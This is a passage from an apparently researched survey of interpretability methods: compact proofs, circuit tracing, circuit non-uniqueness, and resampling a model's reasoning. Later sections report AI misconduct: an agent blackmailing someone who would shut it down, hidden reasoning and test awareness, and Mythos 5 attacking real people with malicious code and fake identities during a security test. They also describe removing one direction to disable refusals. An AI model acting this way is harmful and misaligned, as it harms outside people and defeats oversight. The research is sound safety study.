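Interventions had not been enough to decide between the accounts. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network in which the coset account could not be right, and the results still appeared to support it. The original results were therefore only weak evidence for that account.

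### Explanations as shorter proofs

Wu and colleagues therefore used a different test. Someone who knows how the network works should be able to find out how often it is right, or at least guarantee a minimum, with less computation than running all 14,400 pairs, as someone with only the weights must do. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) introduced this idea with small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. More understanding allowed shorter proofs, and the researchers could grade an explanation by the strength of the guarantee.

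For the shuffling networks, the proof is a calculation in four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network in which every neuron does exactly what the explanation requires.
2. Find the margin by which the idealised network's score for the right answer beats its best wrong one.
3. Work out the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than the difference.

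If the margin is 5 and the scores can differ by at most 3, the real network must be right. If they can differ by as much as 6, the calculation guarantees nothing, even if the network is right every time. The program computes the differences from the real weights, so a false explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't exaggerate it.

The arrows save work in the second step. In the idealised network, a candidate's score depends only on what remains of it after undoing a and b. So if the network is correct for one pair, it is correct for all of them, and one forward pass can check the whole table. The full calculation took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. The saving is small here, but it grows with the number of possible shuffles.

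The arrow explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 trained networks and guaranteed nothing for roughly half. The coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any of them, although their real accuracy averaged 100%.

Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks without a guarantee did not fit the explanation. In some, the neurons did not share one direction, and in others, pairs of arrows were missing. Excluding those networks left 55, with an average guarantee of 91.7%. Yet all 100 networks had the properties that Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues had described, so by the earlier standards all 100 were understood. Wu and colleagues claim to understand about half, so the dispute is resolved for those and still open for the rest.

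A weak guarantee does not prove that an explanation is wrong, because the weakness may come from how the explanation was turned into a calculation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation for the coset account may have been more pessimistic than necessary. They regard the method as a complement to interventions, since a strong guarantee is good evidence for an explanation and a failed intervention is good evidence against one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adds that compact proofs can be used to assess accuracy and simplicity together, using computing time as a proxy for simplicity. An ablation does not measure how much an explanation has simplified.

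The main obstacle to using such proofs on larger networks is what *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* calls "compounding structureless errors". Suppose 100 neurons each differ from their ideal behaviour by 0.1 in no particular pattern. Their errors will mostly cancel and typically add up to about 1, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they add up to 10. Each further layer can increase the total. Language models pose a second difficulty because there is no table of correct continuations to prove anything about. The work on finding the largest number also used proofs only to evaluate existing explanations, and produced no new insight into how its networks operated.

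### Tracing one prompt through a language model

Researchers have mostly tried to explain language models' computations one prompt at a time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. The method, described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, replaces the model's MLPs with components that are easier to interpret, then traces the computation through the resulting model.

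The replacement is a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. A transcoder reads an MLP's input and predicts its output, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. This lets researchers calculate how much one feature contributes to another in a later layer.

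The transcoder makes mistakes, so for each prompt the researchers add the difference between its output and the real MLP's as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also copy the attention patterns (how much each position attends to each of the others) from the original run. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that with these two additions, the replacement preserves the original MLP outputs. It therefore gives the original answer however poor the transcoder is, so the match is no evidence for the explanation. The explanation has to be judged by how much of the path from prompt to answer runs through readable features rather than error nodes.

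The result is an attribution graph, in which each node is an active feature, an error, an input token or a possible output, and each connection shows how much one node contributed to another. The researchers remove the nodes that contribute little and group similar features by hand.

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph shows two parallel paths. In the approximate path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 feed a feature for "the sum is near 92". In the path that tracks the last digit, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feeds one for "the sum ends in 5". Together, the paths select 95. When the researchers prompted the model to explain its answer, its output described the usual school method of carrying the 1.

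The second path is addition modulo 10, so one can compare this explanation with the one Nanda and colleagues gave for addition modulo 113. They showed step by step how a network combines two numbers. The graph shows that a feature responding to a 6 and a 9 leads to a 5, as if from a memorised table, but it does not show how the model recognises that pair of digits.

The graph can help us find where else the model uses this step, including in a list of references, where few people would have thought to look for addition. The same "6 plus 9" feature was active on a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. Adding the journal's volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, which for volume 36 is 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

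### How far the graphs can be trusted

A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about Claude and test it by changing features in the original model. Their best-known case is a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Researchers later also tried it on Opus 4.6. Before the second line began, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, and the graph connected them to the line's last word. Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break changed the second line, but suppressing it at other positions had no effect. When the researchers inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems, the line ended with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature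 for the word.

These tests are not fully independent of the graph. The researchers hold activations before a chosen layer at fixed values, so some of the effects that the graph predicts are bound to appear. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. Some interventions also required unnaturally strong activations. To make the model give a synonym instead of an antonym, the researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their normal activation, which again raises the concern that such tests put the network in states it never enters by itself.

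Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. The published cases are the successes. When the method works, a trained person can often spot the key steps within ten minutes and get the overall picture in an hour or two.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph can show that information arrived from an earlier word, but not why an attention head attended to that word. In a French prompt asking for the opposite of "small", the features for "antonym" seemed to work largely by changing where heads attended, a central part of the computation that the graph could not show.

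A graph can also misrepresent the steps a model takes. Suppose a model works out B from A in one layer and C from B in a later one. A cross-layer feature can respond to A and write C directly into the later layer. The graph then shows one step where the model takes two. Training may even favour this shortcut, because the output stays correct and the penalty on active features is lower. Lindsey and colleagues warn that some of the indirect connections in their graphs may not exist in Claude.

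Finally, each graph describes the computation on only one prompt, whereas Wu and colleagues' guarantee covered every possible input. When the researchers gave the "opposite of small" question in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features in the shared groups were active in all three languages, but only 10 appeared in all three trimmed graphs. Prompts with similar answers can therefore have rather different graphs, and it takes further work to decide whether the mechanism is the same.

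### Later graphs and sparser networks

Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and a group called Decode have since published replications and extensions through Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research. Work published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread added the missing attention step. Queries and keys are both sums of contributions from features, so researchers can divide a head's attention score among pairs of features. They could then confirm some hypotheses that they could not test with the original graphs. But 100 active features at each of two positions make 10,000 pairs for a single head, and the researchers say many questions about attention remain open.

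A graph can also mislead if the labels on its nodes misdescribe the features. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) asked a Claude model for the colour of grass and found two active features that both seemed to mean "green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other did nothing. The second turned out to be about green in the colour codes that programmers use. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing that feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

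They could tell the two apart by looking at which later features each one feeds. To test this more generally, they collected ten groups of similar-looking features, with only one feature in each group affecting the answer to a given prompt, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates. The rankings were scored on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5. Using the passages that activated each feature, which is the usual way to describe one, Claude scored 0.457, only slightly better than guessing. Adding the tokens each feature promotes and its later connections improved the score modestly, to 0.355.

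All these methods analyze a network that has already been trained. Weight-sparse training, which Barez and colleagues class as interpretability by design, instead forces most of the network's weights to zero during training. A neuron in a large transformer normally has more than 10,000 incoming weights. If training leaves only ten of them nonzero, a person can list them and see what each one contributes. In November 2025, a team at OpenAI reported training small transformers on Python code this way. For simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, the circuits were small enough to follow by hand, without a replacement model or error nodes.

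Sparser weights made the models less capable for their size, and the team found it hard to keep larger models readable. A sparse model is also a different network from the ones people use. Its circuit shows one way a transformer can handle quotation marks, but an ordinary model may handle them another way, just as two networks that both arrange numbers in a circle can add them differently.

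## Mathematical limits on what experiments can settle

Two teams had every weight of the card-shuffling networks and still described the computation differently. An experiment they haven't found may settle the disagreement. But some disagreements of this kind would remain after any number of experiments, because several explanations pass every test that researchers apply. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes.

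### Several explanations of one network

XOR ("exclusive or") is about the simplest function for which this goes wrong. It takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One can write it as

(a or b) and not (a and b)

or as

(a and not b) or (b and not a)

The formulas always agree on the answer, but they get there by different steps.

| a, b | a or b | a and b | a and not b | b and not a | XOR |
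|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a network has four hidden neurons, one for each of the middle columns. It adds the first, third and fourth, subtracts the second, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero. An experimenter who tests every combination of switched-off neurons will find that 6 of the 16 possible circuits give the correct output for all four inputs. Only two of the six need every one of their neurons. One consists of the first and second neurons and the other of the third and fourth, so they share no neurons, and each corresponds to one of the formulas.

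A single circuit can also have several readings. In the first pair, the second neuron is on only when the first is too, so "the first is on and the second is off" and "the two neurons differ" both fit everything the network does on real inputs. The experimenter can also treat a neuron's low value as "true", which turns the "a or b" neuron into a "neither a nor b" neuron. There are four ways to label the two neurons this way, which makes eight readings in all. Forcing the first neuron off and the second on gives an output of 0, which rules out the four versions of "the two neurons differ" and leaves four readings that differ only in wording.

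In February 2025, Méloux and colleagues did this kind of enumeration on tiny trained networks, including ones that compute XOR. They found that several circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly and that each circuit had several valid interpretations. When they instead started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, several algorithms matched perfectly, and the same algorithm could match in more than one place.

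An explanation may not have to be unique. Researchers could ask only that it predict the network's behavior or let people control it. If uniqueness matters, perhaps because it is part of what we mean by understanding, researchers need stricter criteria or must require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test.

Even an explanation that correctly describes a working circuit can fail the standard of control. Someone who believed that the first pair was the only XOR circuit might remove it to stop the network computing XOR, but the second pair would still compute it. The explanation that either pair is enough, and that the network adds them up, would have predicted this. Each circuit alone was an incomplete explanation of the four-neuron network, and this longer explanation covers both. It's less clear that one explanation could cover all the rival circuits in a large model.

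### Interchangeable circuits in language models

In an experiment from Goodfire's essay on neurons, removing 18 "Lion King" neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons did not. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many of the neurons such an experiment needs, using two-step riddles and three smaller models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights. For each riddle, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from an easier question about the first step, such as who the main character of *The Lion King* is. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test all of them.

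The full group made the model prefer the first-step answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases. The smallest subset that could do this had one to eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce this preference alone. By the usual standard of evidence, either subset would have counted as the group responsible.

This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only mildly preferred the right answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the dividing line after looking at some of the results, so the pattern is only suggestive. It is plausible, though, because many small changes can reverse the model's preference when two answers are nearly tied. Two subsets that each reverse it are therefore not necessarily two copies of a mechanism. Part of the effect was general disruption, since activations from a different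 riddle also substantially lowered the model's preference for the right answer.

Circuits can also look different while doing the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five Pythia models complete repeated sequences, where the token after "A B C D … A B C" should be D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixture. Running the discovery method ACDC three times for each model and token set gave 75 circuits. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and contained different connections, which looks like evidence that the models copy rare tokens by a different mechanism.

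But a circuit found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between bands made no reliable difference. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that six of them used different components for each rule. The tests found two mechanisms in those six.

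The four-neuron XOR network shows how a search can produce different circuits from one mechanism. ACDC tests connections one at a time, so the order matters. If we test the neurons in the same way, starting from the left of the table, we can remove the first two, but then we need the last two. If we start from the right, we keep the first two instead. Small differences in the inputs could similarly decide which of two interchangeable connections ACDC removes first.

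Makou and colleagues noticed the agreement between their circuits only because they kept exactly the connections ACDC selected. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, which in this case raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits. Their results suggest that non-uniqueness is less serious for algorithms than for lists of connections. If 75 lists describe the same copying procedure, a researcher can learn the procedure from any of them, but shouldn't read much into which connections that list includes.

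### When the map can be anything

Researchers need a definition of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm, and they usually choose causal abstraction. It starts with a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the answer as making the matching change in the network.

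Suppose the proposed algorithm is the first XOR formula. Run it on the input (1, 0), but give "a or b" the value it has on (0, 0), which is 0. The algorithm now outputs 0 instead of 1. To test the network, an experimenter does the following:

1. Run it on both inputs and save the activations at the chosen layer.
2. Use the map to translate both sets of activations into variables.
3. Replace "a or b" in the first set with its value from the second.
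4. Translate the result back into activations, and let the later layers finish the run.

The algorithm passes if the network's answer matches the algorithm's in every such test, an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) criticises this definition as all or nothing, which makes it hard to apply to an explanation that is partly right.

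Distributed alignment search trains a map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables, and it normally allows only linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, almost any network that performs a task can be matched perfectly to almost any algorithm for that task.

The proof uses a map that can work like a lookup table. If every input produces a different activation, the map can identify the input from the activation and calculate the variables of whichever algorithm the experimenter proposes. After the swap, the map only has to return an activation that makes the later layers produce the algorithm's answer. With one table, a layer of an XOR network appears to compute "a or b", and with another, the same layer appears to compute "a and not b". Both interpretations pass every test because the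 map itself calculates the algorithm's variables.

The proof relies on five assumptions. It must be possible to list the inputs, as with text. No layer may lose information about the input. For each possible answer, every layer must have some activation that leads to it. The network must have enough parts, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps, and it must already do the task correctly. Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for language models, though they acknowledge that the second and third can fail.

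A proof that a map exists doesn't show that training will find it, so experiments tested whether it does. In one task, a small network had to judge whether two pairs of items were both matching or both non-matching. A flexible map reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on an untrained network with random weights. On Pythia language models with random weights, a flexible map reached about 100% for an algorithm that chooses between two names, as in the sentences about Mary and John. These models couldn't do the task at all, so the results go beyond the theorem. Much as a probe can find sentiment in a random network, the map could use the information about the sentence that the random layers had preserved and solve the task itself.

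Flexible maps did not fit everything. One of the three algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tried on the small network stayed near 50% with every kind of map, probably because the map was still too small. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, accuracy was low. Testing on unfamiliar inputs therefore gives some protection, although the maps did generalise to new sentences of the kind they had been trained on.

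The obvious response is to return to linear maps, which can't act as lookup tables for a large set of inputs, so high accuracy is informative again. In the largest Pythia model tested, with 410 million weights, linear maps came close to 100% accuracy only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's progress on the task. A flexible map scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before training.

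Restricting the maps to linear ones assumes that the network stores the variables linearly, which is part of what researchers are trying to find out. If the accuracy is low, either the network doesn't use the algorithm or it stores the variables nonlinearly. In the small trained network, the key variables seemed to become much harder to find in the third layer with linear maps, but not with flexible ones. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear results but say they can't formally justify this. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too had learned some of the task.

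Researchers have no agreed way to decide how flexible a map is too flexible, and they argued over the same question about probes for years without resolving it. Reporting the accuracy for several kinds of map, on trained and random networks, at least shows readers how much the result depends on the choice of map.

### Searching for the smallest circuit

Even if researchers agreed on what counts as a good circuit, they would still have to find one, and there are too many candidates to test them all. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which can form 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, different sets. Testing every set at a billion per second would take about 7 × 10²⁶ years.

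A search through many candidates can still be easy if there is a shortcut. A pack of cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, but a child can sort one in a few minutes. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether circuit discovery has such shortcuts. They analysed stand-alone MLPs and treated each neuron as a separate part.

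In one of their problems, the researcher has a network, an input and a size limit, and must find a set of neurons within the limit that produces the network's answer on that input when everything else is switched off. Checking a proposed set takes one run. Finding one belongs to a large family of problems called NP-complete. A method that always solved any one of these problems quickly could be adapted to solve all of them quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

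| What the researcher wants | For a known input or inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A small circuit that works alone | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| A small set whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set to patch that produces a chosen output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set that overlaps every working circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| The number of small circuits that work | #P-complete | #P-hard |
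| A working circuit with one neuron known to be essential | Fast | Unknown |
| Neurons active on one set of inputs and not another | Fast | Unknown |

"NP-hard" means at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder, because even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out a failure on every possible input. A circuit that is easy to confirm on a hundred prompts can therefore be practically impossible to confirm in general. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look faithful in tests often fail elsewhere. The counting problems matter because a researcher who has found one working circuit would like to know how many others there are.

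Accepting a circuit that is only close to the smallest doesn't make the small-circuit problem tractable. Adolfi and colleagues showed this for five standard kinds of approximation. Keeping the network shallow doesn't make the problem tractable either.

Searching is easier when the researcher asks for less. In the second-to-last kind of search in the table, the researcher wants any circuit that works, along with one neuron that it can't do without. The researcher can switch neurons off one after another until the answer changes. The neurons that were running just before the change form a working circuit, and the last neuron switched off is essential to it. This takes at most about a million runs for a network with a million neurons, but the circuit may contain any number of neurons that it doesn't need.

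Adolfi and colleagues see ACDC as a method of roughly this kind. It is fast, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems, but it is well suited to finding circuits with both essential and superfluous parts. That would also explain why its results vary so much between tasks and settings.

All the hardness results concern the worst case. They show that no method is likely to be fast on every network, including networks designed to be difficult, but a trained network may be easier. For the NP-complete problems, researchers could also use SAT solvers, programs that work well in practice on many problems that are just as hard in theory. If the circuit is very small, they can test every possible set of attention heads. GPT-2 small has only 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three. But the circuit that Wang and colleagues described for choosing between two names has 26 heads, and there are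 about 3 × 10²⁸ sets of that size, too many to test.

Adolfi and colleagues warn against assuming that circuits are easy to find in trained networks. They think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because different discovery methods often find different circuits, and many of those circuits are unfaithful. ACDC's good results on planted circuits are some evidence that circuits can be easy to find, but those networks were tiny and contained a compact circuit.

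### The price of being sure

Suppose a search has found a promising set of heads, and a researcher wants to be confident that the set does what it seems to do. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how many experiments this takes. The number depends on a quantity called D*. The researcher's claim would be false if the network had certain other mechanisms. D* is the average amount of evidence that one trial gives for the network's real mechanism over whichever of these alternatives is hardest to rule out, when the researcher chooses the trials as well as possible.

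If D* is zero, no number of trials can certify the claim. If it is positive, a method that wrongly certifies a false claim with probability at most α needs an average of at least

ln(1/α) / D*

trials to certify a true one. He and colleagues also proved that an experimenter who starts out knowing nothing about the mechanism can get close to this minimum when α is very small.

Their clearest example of zero is a pair of networks, one with units that feed back into each other and the other a simple chain. Two steps after an input, both give the same outputs with the same probabilities, so setting only the input and reading the output at that point can never tell them apart. With recordings from a single internal unit, it takes about 17 trials to tell them apart at odds of 20 to 1. The example is an argument for access to a network's insides, and it shows that the limit depends on which experiments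 are allowed.

In one experiment by He and colleagues, small networks read a string of 0s and 1s and tracked whether the number of 1s so far was odd. Each trial copied in the activations of a few hidden units from another run. The trial succeeded if the output changed the way it would if those units carried the running answer. The claim was that some set of at most three units succeeds more than 90% of the time. In one case, the best set's true success rate was 94%.

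The nearest way for the claim to be false is a rate of exactly 90%. Each success is 0.94/0.90 = 1.044 times as likely at a rate of 94% as at 90%, and each failure is 0.06/0.10 = 0.6 times as likely. Taking logarithms, the average evidence per trial is

D* = 0.94 ln(1.044) + 0.06 ln(0.6) ≈ 0.01023

For a 5% risk of error, ln(1/0.05) is about 3.00, and dividing gives a minimum of 293 trials. The best of He and colleagues' practical methods needed a median of 1,280 trials, partly because it had to identify the good one among 42 candidate sets.

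| True success rate of the best set | Minimum average number of trials | Median number needed |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 293 | 1,280 |
| 92% | 1,260 | 5,810 |
| 91% | 5,230 | 22,500 |

Halving the distance between a circuit's true accuracy and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed to tell which side of the threshold it is on. Researchers usually ignore this and estimate the accuracy on a fixed batch of prompts, then compare it with the threshold. In simulations by He and colleagues of claims that were false by half a percentage point, a batch of 100 prompts led to the wrong conclusion 38% of the time, and a batch of 2,000 did so 16% of the time.

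### Equal accuracy, different circuits

He and colleagues also used these tests to compare networks that perform equally well. All 30 of their odd-or-even networks were 100% accurate. At the 90% threshold, ten needed two hidden units to carry the answer, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

They found the same in language models on the Mary and John task. GPT-2 small needed three attention heads. Five models with the same architecture, which differed from one another only in their random starting weights, each needed two. All six models got about 99% or more of the sentences right. In each of the five, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads was enough, so by this criterion the smallest circuit was unique. But the number of heads needed depends on the criterion's threshold. GPT-2 small's three heads succeeded 90.5% of the time. At a threshold of 95%, GPT-2 small needs four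 heads and two of the other five models need three.

Larger models have too many sets of heads to tabulate, so He and colleagues searched for promising sets first. They studied seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights on up to three tasks: choosing the right name, recalling a country's capital, and answering multiple-choice questions. Before the final experiments, they wrote down each claim, such as "at most three heads are enough", and predicted how many trials they would need to certify it. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 trials each. For 89% of them, the number of trials was within the predicted range.

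The enormous number of possible sets hardly affected how many trials it took to show that some set of heads is enough, because one working example proves it. Showing that no smaller set would do takes many more trials, about a thousand to rule out every single head in a model and 100,000 to 300,000 to rule out every pair. Where both could be shown, the exact size of the smallest set sometimes differed between closely related models. To recall capitals, Qwen2.5 needs two heads in its version with 1.5 billion weights and three in the versions with 0.5 and 3 billion.

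These certificates avoid the problem of uniqueness by claiming less. "Some set of three heads is enough" stays true if ten other sets are also enough, and it doesn't explain how the heads do it. The three heads that He and colleagues found in GPT-2 small are consistent with the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit because the two studies measured different things. He and colleagues swapped the heads' outputs only at the last word and left the rest of the model running. Their three heads are in layers 7 and 8, where Wang and colleagues found the heads that turn the name movers away from the repeated name. Changing the signal there is enough to change the answer. The task still requires the earlier heads that detect the repetition and the later ones that copy the name, but the smallest set to swap doesn't need to include them.

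The same applies to a claim that matters more for safety. Instruction-tuned models refuse many harmful requests. He and colleagues certified, with 120 to 200 trials per model, that removing one direction from the residual stream stops most refusals. Five models that had refused 65% to 91% of harmful requests then refused at most 1.4%. An engineer can rely on that result for requests like those tested, but it doesn't explain how a model recognises that a request is harmful.

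## Resetting and rerunning language models to explain their behaviour

Researchers can return a language model to some point in its own output, change a sentence, and let it write the rest again as often as they like. This changes the text rather than something inside the network, such as a neuron, an attention head or a direction in the residual stream. The method requires no theory of features or circuits, so it works on the largest models and on behaviour that unfolds over hours.

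### What a reset restores

A program with a transformer's weights and the text so far can recompute all the keys and values the model has stored. Restoring the model's state at any token therefore requires only the weights and a complete transcript of what it read and wrote. Some companies show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, which isn't enough to restore the exact state.

Restoring the state does not determine what comes next, because the program normally draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Rerunning the model many times from the same state shows how often it does something, which a single transcript can't. In one case from Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of several security incidents, an internal research model attacked real outside systems that its reasoning had described as a replica of the internet, and stopped once its reasoning described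 them as real. When the researchers resampled from points in the transcript, the model continued the attack in most of the new runs. Anyone who read only the original transcript would probably conclude that the model leaves real targets alone.

Resetting a model also doesn't restore anything outside it. If an agent has sent an email, rerunning the agent won't unsend it, and researchers can't ask the recipient to reply again for each of a hundred reruns. They therefore often use a second language model to simulate the replies from websites, people and programs.

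### Why identical prompts can give different answers

The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the program always takes the token with the highest score, so the same text should produce the same continuation every time, but in practice it often doesn't. Horace He and others at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab studied this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). They asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights 1,000 times at temperature zero to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then, on Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

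Rounding can make a language model produce different texts when it is rerun on the same prompt. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software may split up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the texts diverge from there.

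The Thinking Machines team rewrote three operations (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) so that they add up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The fix slows the model. In a test on a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

This irregularity comes from the serving software and is a small obstacle to explanation. Researchers need the fixed order when they compare a single run with a neuron on to a single run with it off, because otherwise the difference might come from the batch. They can mostly ignore the irregularity when they compare hundreds of random continuations, since random sampling causes far more variation than the batch does.

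### Which sentences matter

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used resampling to find which steps affect the answer. They took mathematics problems that a model with 14 billion weights solves only some of the time. For each sentence in a solution, they had the model continue 100 times from just before that sentence, writing something new in its place, and compared these continuations with ones that kept the original sentence.

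When researchers removed a sentence from a model's reasoning and reran the model from that point, it often wrote the same sentence in other words, which would have hidden the sentence's effect. They therefore kept only the continuations in which the replacement had a different meaning, and measured how far the final answers shifted. If, for example, 80% of continuations reach the right answer with the original sentence and 30% with a replacement, the sentence is a turning point. If both figures are 80%, the model would have reached the right answer just as often without it.

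One problem asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five digits by four and got 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 has only three digits in binary (110). The turning point was a sentence that contained no calculation and only proposed converting the number to decimal instead. Across the solutions, the sentences with the largest effects tended to be plans, doubts and changes of direction. Sentences that carried out calculations were more common but typically mattered less, presumably because an earlier plan had already determined them.

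A follow-up, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), applied resampling to tests in which a model working as a company's agent can blackmail someone who is about to shut it down. The models sometimes mentioned self-preservation in their reasoning. Resampling those sentences had little effect on how often the models went on to blackmail, although a reader would naturally take self-preservation for the motive.

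Macar and colleagues also found something like self-repair. After they removed a sentence, the model often wrote the same idea again later, so a single removal made the idea look unimportant. They therefore resampled again whenever the idea came back. Important plans were hard to remove this way, but removing them had a large effect. Sentences that the researchers wrote and inserted had smaller and less stable effects than sentences the model had produced. This resembles a problem with patching activations, which can put a network into a state it never enters by itself.

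Resampling a sentence can only reveal the influence of what the sentence contains. *Thought Branches* includes prompts with a hint that changed the model's answer even though its reasoning never mentioned the hint. When the researchers moved part of that reasoning to a prompt without the hint, the answers still leaned towards the hinted one. The hint's influence had built up gradually over many sentences, none of which looked suspicious.

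If the model does the relevant work inside its forward passes and writes none of it down, there is no intermediate step to resample. This seems to happen. For example, Anthropic's natural language autoencoders suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested, though its output never mentioned this. Researchers can still change the prompt and see whether the answer changes, but they learn only that something in the prompt mattered.

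### An attack during a security test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated networks and retrieve a protected piece of data. According to its *Incident Report*, a model took action against real people or organisations on the internet in 10 of the 122 runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The attempt failed, and the institute found no resulting harm.

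The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It had also made mistakes in some of the instructions, which seemed to leave no permitted way to solve the challenge. The model also went out of bounds in some runs with usable instructions, so those mistakes can't explain every case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

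During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. The simplest explanation is that the model mistook a real person for a simulated one and would have stopped if it had known otherwise. Researchers can test this by resetting the model, telling it that the person is real, and checking whether it stops.

### Replaying the attack with better information

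Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reset and reran the model for UK AISI. In long tasks, the testing software periodically condenses the history into a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers reset to a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, which was convenient because it reduced the model's whole past to a few pages of text that they could edit.

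The researchers first replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. Then they prepared 16 edits that made the truth clearer. Some added facts, for example that the maintainer's account was much older than the exercise, that the model was on the live public internet, that the maintainer was outside the scope of the test, and that the attack would affect real people. Others removed details that the model had cited as signs of a simulation.

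The researchers ran 25 replays of Mythos 5 with none of the edits, 25 with two, and so on up to all 16. Each replay could last up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's actions, and Claude Opus 5 judged whether the model continued the attack, counting preparation for a further attack as continuing. In separate runs from the same starting points, the researchers asked Mythos 5 direct questions, such as whether continuing would harm a real person.

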